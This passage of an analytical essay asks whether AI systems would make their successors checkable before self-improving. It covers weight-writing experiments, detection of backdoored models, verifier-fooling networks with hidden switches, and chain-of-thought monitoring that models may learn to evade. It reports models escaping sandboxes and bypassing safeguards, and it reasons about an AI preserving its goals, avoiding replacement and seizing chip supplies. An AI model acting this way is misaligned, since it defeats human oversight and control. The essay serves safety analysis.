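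In one experiment, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the trained network was a weak comparison, because another team has reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned one, though possibly under different conditions. Astra did equally well on a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that existed nowhere else, so it hadn't just memorised a network.

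But Astra wrote a program in the form of a network. In MIT's version, only 815 of the weights are nonzero. In the first layer, two units work out the ball's direction and four its landing point, and the second layer steers the paddle to that point. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the replication's networks back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that the researchers tried. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same pattern in small language models that the MIT team had released. About 99% of their weights are exactly zero, and most of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two.

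Astra did much worse when there was no obvious program to write. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same shape is right 97% of the time. So writing weights directly doesn't yet help with the judgements that require learned weights. Where it does work, the AI has to find a program first, and Goworek and colleagues found that every model did better when it wrote the program in Python.

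#### What a model sees in another network's weights

To check a successor, an AI needs to read weights more than it needs to write them. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game every time when given the weights of four game-playing networks, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. However, the first layer of these networks is almost a map of the board, and people can see much the same thing in a simple heat map. On three new games, Astra usually worked out where the objects were but missed most of what the actions did. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one that the player avoids.

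Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. One had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals, but Ahmed had reordered its ten outputs. Opus 5.5 correctly found which outputs belonged together but named them in the usual order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals. Ahmed concludes that the model does accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. An AI examining its successor might make the same mistake, because it would expect to find its own goals there.

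Goworek and colleagues also tested something close to inspecting a successor. They gave Astra two language models as plain text, each with 190 million weights, and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model would write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. When the researchers had mixed the poison in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all ten runs. When they had added it in a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did. In another test, Astra did no better than chance at telling a harmless adapter (a small set of extra weights) from one with a hidden trigger.

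The extra-training case is the most relevant to self-improvement, because an AI's next version will often be the current one with more training. The two sets of weights then differ by small amounts almost everywhere, so a harmful change is hard to tell from the others. The models in this test were also tiny compared with GPT-3, which is more than 900 times as large.

Astra's best-known repair depended on more than reading. The MIT team gave it Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights that did badly on mathematics problems. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the repair in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("Like gene editing for neural networks"). Qwen hit the length limit in 93% of its answers, usually because it kept repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Only 33%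 of answers then hit the limit, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Astra could use Python and test Qwen on practice problems to guide its edit. The edit gave Qwen no new mathematical ability, and Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. The same approach brought no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself and made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra.

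*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks of this kind. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An AI that can't tell the difference might keep editing itself to try to make an impossible change.

If these abilities grow, an AI might eventually follow its successor's reasoning in the weights without writing it down as a program. It would then have much of what proponents of the older view wanted from readable code, without any loss of speed. Other parties would still have to rely on the AI's report of what it had seen.

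### Weights that come with a proof

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) added proofs of correctness to weight-writing. Sessions of a Claude model received a plain-language task description and a fixed network layout, and wrote a short Python program that set every weight. The 15 networks in the main set have between 127 and 194,618 weights and do tasks such as finding checks in chess, reading Roman numerals and validating card numbers. The researchers proved that 12 of them give the exact answer on every input in a stated range, after correcting one number in one network.

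The card-number network shows how such a proof can be short. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, and running them all through the network at a billion a second would take almost four months. A program can instead add the effects of the digits one at a time. The totals inside the network then reach only 145 different states, and by following those states the program covers every card number in a tenth of a second. There are so few states because Claude chose simple weights to fit a plan. A network of the same design, given ordinary training on more than ten million examples, did no better than chance.

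These proofs can catch errors that tests overlook. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately damaged single weights and found 567 changes that made a network inexact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them, or 7.4%, while the proof methods were right every time. A proof can also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths passed every test on graphs with up to 200 points, but the proof shows that it is wrong for any distance above 4,096.

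The method also worked on new tasks. Claude's first attempt was provably exact on 25 of 30 randomly generated specifications. The other five were tax schedules, and their networks were off by at most 11 cents at any whole-dollar income up to $2 million.

These are the strongest guarantees in the November work for an agent that wants to keep its goals, but they cover the parts of the agent's work where it needs them least. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified no transformers, and every task they certified has an exact or mathematically optimal answer. They acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a standalone rule. A certified network could be useful as an exact component of a larger learned network, but the AI would have to make sure the larger network used it, since Somani found that a model can bypass an inserted program.

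### Proofs about a network left as it is

An AI might instead keep its successor as an ordinary trained network and try to prove properties of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These networks attend much more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most. A proof can therefore group the inputs, for example by the largest number, the second-largest number and the last number in the list, and check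 only the worst case in each group. There are at most 64³ such groups, or about 262,000.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds on its accuracy. But shorter proofs tended to guarantee less. For example, a network might be right 99.9% of the time, but have a short proof that guarantees only 80%.

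Much of the loss comes from what the explanation leaves out. A short proof replaces part of the network with a simple description and sets a limit on the remaining error. If 100 parts each have an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, the errors will usually cancel enough to leave a total of about 1. Without proof that they cancel, the limit has to allow for a total of 10. Larger networks have more parts, and Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors with no known structure as a central obstacle.

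This kind of proof gives the agent in the older view only part of what it wants. A bound on average accuracy allows a successor to fail on a small share of inputs, and those might be the ones where it could do the most damage. An AI could try to prove a stricter claim, such as that its successor never deletes a backup, but that proof would have to hold for every input. It would also need a specification, which is easy to write for a task like finding the largest number but which no one has written for the goals of a trained network.

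The approach still suggests that an AI needs to understand its network well enough to shorten a proof, and that it could use this understanding without replacing the network with readable code. The AI would do the computation for the proof once, while a readable successor would need more computation every time it ran.

#### When the proof and the machine disagree

Even a valid proof may not hold on the machine that runs the network. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the chip adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218.

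Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behavior when they detect such differences. Such a network can satisfy a verifier and then break the verified property in use. The networks fooled every verifier tested.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem for most of their networks by keeping every sum small enough for the computer to represent exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter. For the others, they put a limit on the rounding error. Their guarantees still depend on the number format. In the 16-bit formats that AI chips often use for speed, the shortest-path network fails at the first step. An AI that moved its successor to different chips might have to redo the proof.

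A hidden switch of this sort is a bigger worry for people who receive a proof from an AI they don't trust than for an AI relying on a proof about a successor it trained itself. The untrusted AI could have put the switch there, whereas ordinary training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

### Whether an AI would hold back

If none of these methods gave enough assurance, an AI might decide not to improve itself, as Salib argues. A simple calculation shows what the decision would depend on.

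Let v be the share of its goals that the AI expects to achieve if it stays as it is, and p the chance that its successor would have other goals. Suppose that a faithful successor would achieve everything and an unfaithful one nothing. Improving itself is then worth the risk only if

1 − p > v.

An AI that expects to achieve 90% of its goals without changing should accept a risk of at most 10%. But one that expects to achieve only 5%, because it expects its developers to replace it next year, should accept a risk of up to 95%. Refusing to build a successor protects an AI's goals only if nobody else builds one that displaces it. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is already secure from replacement.

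An AI that couldn't trust retraining could still improve its scaffold, run on faster chips or make more copies of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without changing any weights. A new scaffold can affect what a system pursues, because instructions and stored memories steer the model, but the AI can read them before it accepts them. On this reading, Salib's argument implies slower, safer self-improvement, at least until these methods stop yielding improvements.

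Claude already does much of the work on the models that will replace it, so present systems show no obvious reluctance to build their successors. This is weak evidence against Salib, whose argument concerns systems that care what their successors want. A model trained to finish its current task may have no such concern, and then it has no reason of its own to build a successor or to refuse. Anthropic thinks future models might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve alignment, but also that the rare misalignment in today's models might grow as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

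An AI that did hold back would have a good reason to work on ways of trusting a successor. A checkable design would be one candidate, but it would have to compete with methods that take fewer resources. For example, if supervision by a weaker model worked at full scale, the AI could train a successor made of ordinary opaque weights and avoid the extra computing power needed to run a readable one.

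## Whether competition would leave room for the rewrite

Cheaper ways of trusting a successor become more attractive when a competitor is catching up. A company that switched to a checkable design would pay for extra computing power during training, and its customers would pay more whenever they used the system. Whoever switches bears the cost immediately, but the lower risk of disaster is a benefit that comes slowly, over many later changes, and much of it goes to other people.

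### The lag in years

How far a developer would fall behind depends on how fast its rivals improve. Effective compute is the computation that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose that a rival's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and that a checkable design needs c times as much of it as an opaque design of the same capability. With equal funding, the checkable system performs as well as the rival did when it had 1/c of its present compute. If that was L years ago, then gᴸ = c, so

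L = ln c / ln g.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also make each unit three times as effective every year, g rises from 5 to 15.

| Extra compute needed (c) | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

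Gao and colleagues estimated the factors of 100 and 1,000 for small weight-sparse models. The lags are right only if the same factors hold for large ones, which nobody has tested. The formula also assumes that growth is steady and that new algorithms help both designs equally. Weight-sparse models are only partly readable, so a design that allowed proofs about its behavior might need even more compute.

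Figures from OpenAI allow a rough check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the average loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT in 2022, had a loss of about 0.99. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. If loss is roughly proportional to compute^−0.06, as experiments with smaller language models suggest, a hundredfold cut in compute raises 0.76 to about 1.00. A company that gave up a factor of 100 in compute for readability would therefore be back at roughly GPT-3.5, nearly four years behind. That lag is longer than the formula gives, but the exponent comes from different text and much smaller models, so the two results agree about as well as could be expected.

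Faster progress shortens the lag but doesn't make it less serious. If AI researchers raised g to 1,000, a factor of 100 would mean a lag of eight months, but the rival would improve as much in that time as it would in 20 months with g at 15.

The lag shrinks if the checkable design improves faster than the opaque one. If its effective compute grows by a factor of h each year, it catches up after

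ln c / (ln h − ln g) years.

With h = 30 and g = 15, the overhead halves every year, so a factor of 100 takes 6.6 years to disappear and a factor of 1,000 takes ten. If the overhead fell tenfold every year, they would take two and three years. However, if the superposition argument is right, some of the overhead would never disappear. With g = 15, a permanent factor of four would keep the checkable design about six months behind.

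### What developers gave up for safety in 2026

Several companies gave up some time for safety in 2026, though none has had to give up years of progress for a readable system. How much time they gave up depended on how far ahead they thought they were. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

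Under the lag formula, a developer that is L years ahead can use a design that needs up to gᴸ times as much compute before it loses the lead. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's October remark that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If the lead was four months and g was 15, Anthropic could have used a design that needed about 2.5 times as much compute, but one that needed 100 times as much would have far exceeded the limit.

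In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training again in September because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and gained access to the internet, and later said that this second pause had a "real competitive cost". It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, so customers waited weeks for a newer model.

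In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's role in building its successors could grow faster than people's ability to control them. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

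At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Using a model, Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because most progress comes from research, which continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, because it would then delay the full automation of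 AI research by about two weeks.

Outsiders can't confirm even these sacrifices because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons. But Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, and the company probably expected to sacrifice something.

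All these sacrifices lasted between a few weeks and a few months. A lag of 1.7 to 4.3 years is 15 to 37 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and the company would fall behind in capability by the full lag rather than a few days.

### Rival companies and states

If only one company rebuilt its models, it would lose the lead to a rival that would probably use an opaque system. In June, Anthropic made the same point about pauses, saying that a company can stop by itself at once, but that this mainly changes who leads. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Each developer would need proof that the others had stopped, because anyone who continued in secret could take the lead, but training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

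Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a race to the top. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, though Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access an employee has. Companies that admit evaluators give up some secrecy and accept some inconvenience, but there is no evidence that a race to the top could persuade them to adopt something that sets them back by years.

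States face the same problem with higher stakes. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an agreement with China. An agreement would leave room for a checkable design only if every party waited until the design was ready. If the parties only slowed down together for two years, any that then switched to the checkable design would still fall behind those that didn't.

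While companies and states compete like this, the most capable systems will probably remain trained networks. Competition also encourages developers to move exact tasks into ordinary code, because that makes a system faster and more reliable. It therefore favours the view that AI keeps its weights, along with the parts of the intermediate view that take less work.

### Rival AI systems

If the competitors were AI systems acting for themselves, an AI that switched to a design needing a hundred times as much computation could run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. It would also have less time to recover, because its rivals could copy themselves and act on new discoveries within hours. An AI that refused to improve itself to avoid losing its goals would face the same problem.

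Readable code could help competing AI systems agree to stop racing, a use it lacks in a contest between companies. Two systems might both prefer to stop, but only if the other does too. If each could read and verify the other's program, each could prove that it would keep the agreement as long as the other did. Nobody can prove this about a trained network, even if it agrees to the same terms.

Each AI would still have to show that the program it disclosed was the one in control, and that no other copy of it was running elsewhere. It would be easier for the two AIs to write a small verified program together and give it control of the chips they both use. That program could block any training job that their agreement forbids, and neither AI would have to change its own design. Rivalry between AI systems therefore favours the intermediate view, if they can find all the relevant chips. Without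 an arrangement like this, they would be under at least as much pressure to keep using opaque weights as competing companies are.

### One system with a secure lead

The oldest view is most likely to be right if one AI is so far ahead that nobody can catch up. When g is 15, a three-year lead would cover a factor of more than 3,000. If the AI had no rivals at all, a four-year delay would matter very little compared with everything it planned to do afterwards. It would also expect to keep changing itself for a very long time, so even a tiny risk per change would be worth removing.

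Even this AI might put off the rewrite. Suppose it needs to make 20 more changes to its opaque network to get so far ahead that no rival could catch up, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining its goals. The total risk is about 2%. If the delay from rebuilding itself first would give a rival a 10% chance of overtaking it, it should make the 20 changes first and rebuild itself later. Waiting would also give it time to find a checkable design that needs fewer resources.

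The delay could be long, because an AI that can't rule out a hidden competitor can't be sure its lead is secure. It might first try to gain control of the world's supply of advanced chips. That period would be the most dangerous for people, because the AI would be taking its most consequential actions while it was still an opaque network. Once it was secure, it would rebuild itself only if less computationally intensive ways of trusting a successor still left a risk it cared about.

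### Readable reasoning under pressure

Today's leading models already have one readable part, the chain of thought, which competition could erode. A reasoning model writes this text to work through a problem before answering. People or other models can read it and may notice, for example, a plan to cheat on a test. The weights remain opaque, but the network does only a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it has to do long calculations partly in writing.

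Developers got readable reasoning without giving up any capability. They trained models to reason in text because it improved the answers, and the text was readable because the models had learned from human writing. But training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Each token also takes computing time, so an unreadable shorthand half as long would halve the computing time spent on reasoning. A larger network can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the evidence and still cheat.

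OpenAI wants to keep its models monitorable, but acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* that this has become harder as they have grown more capable. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to deteriorate further, and models to detect more often that they are being tested or trained. If developers struggle to preserve a kind of legibility that improved performance when they introduced it, they are unlikely to choose one that requires 100 times as much compute.

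However, the decline has led OpenAI to propose a rule that could reward legible systems. Pachocki suggests common limits, based partly on loss, that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, also want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

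Under such a limit, a company with a checkable design could keep improving it while its rivals waited. With a factor of 100 and g at 15, the checkable design would take 1.7 years to match the capability of the opaque models at the limit, and it would move ahead if the limit lasted longer. But another kind of monitor, perhaps one that reads the weights directly, might reach the milestone first, and the opaque models could then continue improving. Nobody has agreed to the limits yet. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can keep up.

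### Where checking pays

In some industries, customers and regulators already make it worth paying for designs that can be checked. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors that got certain divisions wrong, at a cost of $475 million. Chip makers then used formal verification much more. A proof that costs a few million dollars is cheap compared with a recall, and it doesn't slow the finished chip. In aviation, developers of critical software must trace their code back to written requirements, which nobody knows how to do for the weights of a large network. Since 2011, the industry's standards have also let developers use proofs in place of some tests.

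Amodei often compares AI with aircraft. In June he proposed that independent testers examine models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and that the government be able to block those that fail, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). He repeated the comparison in November and argued that compliance should be mandatory because one careless company could endanger everyone. He would let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI").

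But these proposals ask for evidence that a model is safe, and an opaque model could provide it by passing tests. A developer could also comply with California's and New York's laws using an opaque model, since they require developers to test their models and publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to get round them. He says Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it works by. Such rules would reward a checkable design only if regulators stopped accepting test results as sufficient evidence, perhaps because models had learned to recognise the tests.

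Liability works in a similar way. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L here stands for the size of the loss. Suppose that verifying the software that controls a model's access to a power grid costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $15 million, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. Making the model itself readable could turn a $1 billion training run into a $100 billion one. A court would call that reasonable only if it prevented an expected loss of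 more than $99 billion. Catastrophes could be that large, but a company can't pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them.

Security is also a reason to verify the software around a model before rewriting the model itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that during its delay, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and began replacing outside software with its own. Verification could prevent many of the flaws that let intruders steal a model's weights. Making the model itself readable could make a theft more damaging, because a thief can already run stolen weights, but a competitor could also learn from a readable program how the model works and how to improve it.

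A law could remove the disadvantage among the companies it covers by requiring all of them to use checkable designs for the same jobs. It could start with control of power grids or of an AI's own training, because failures there could do serious damage and parts of the work have exact specifications. The companies would then lag only behind developers in countries without such a law, and how far would depend on how much of each system the law covers.
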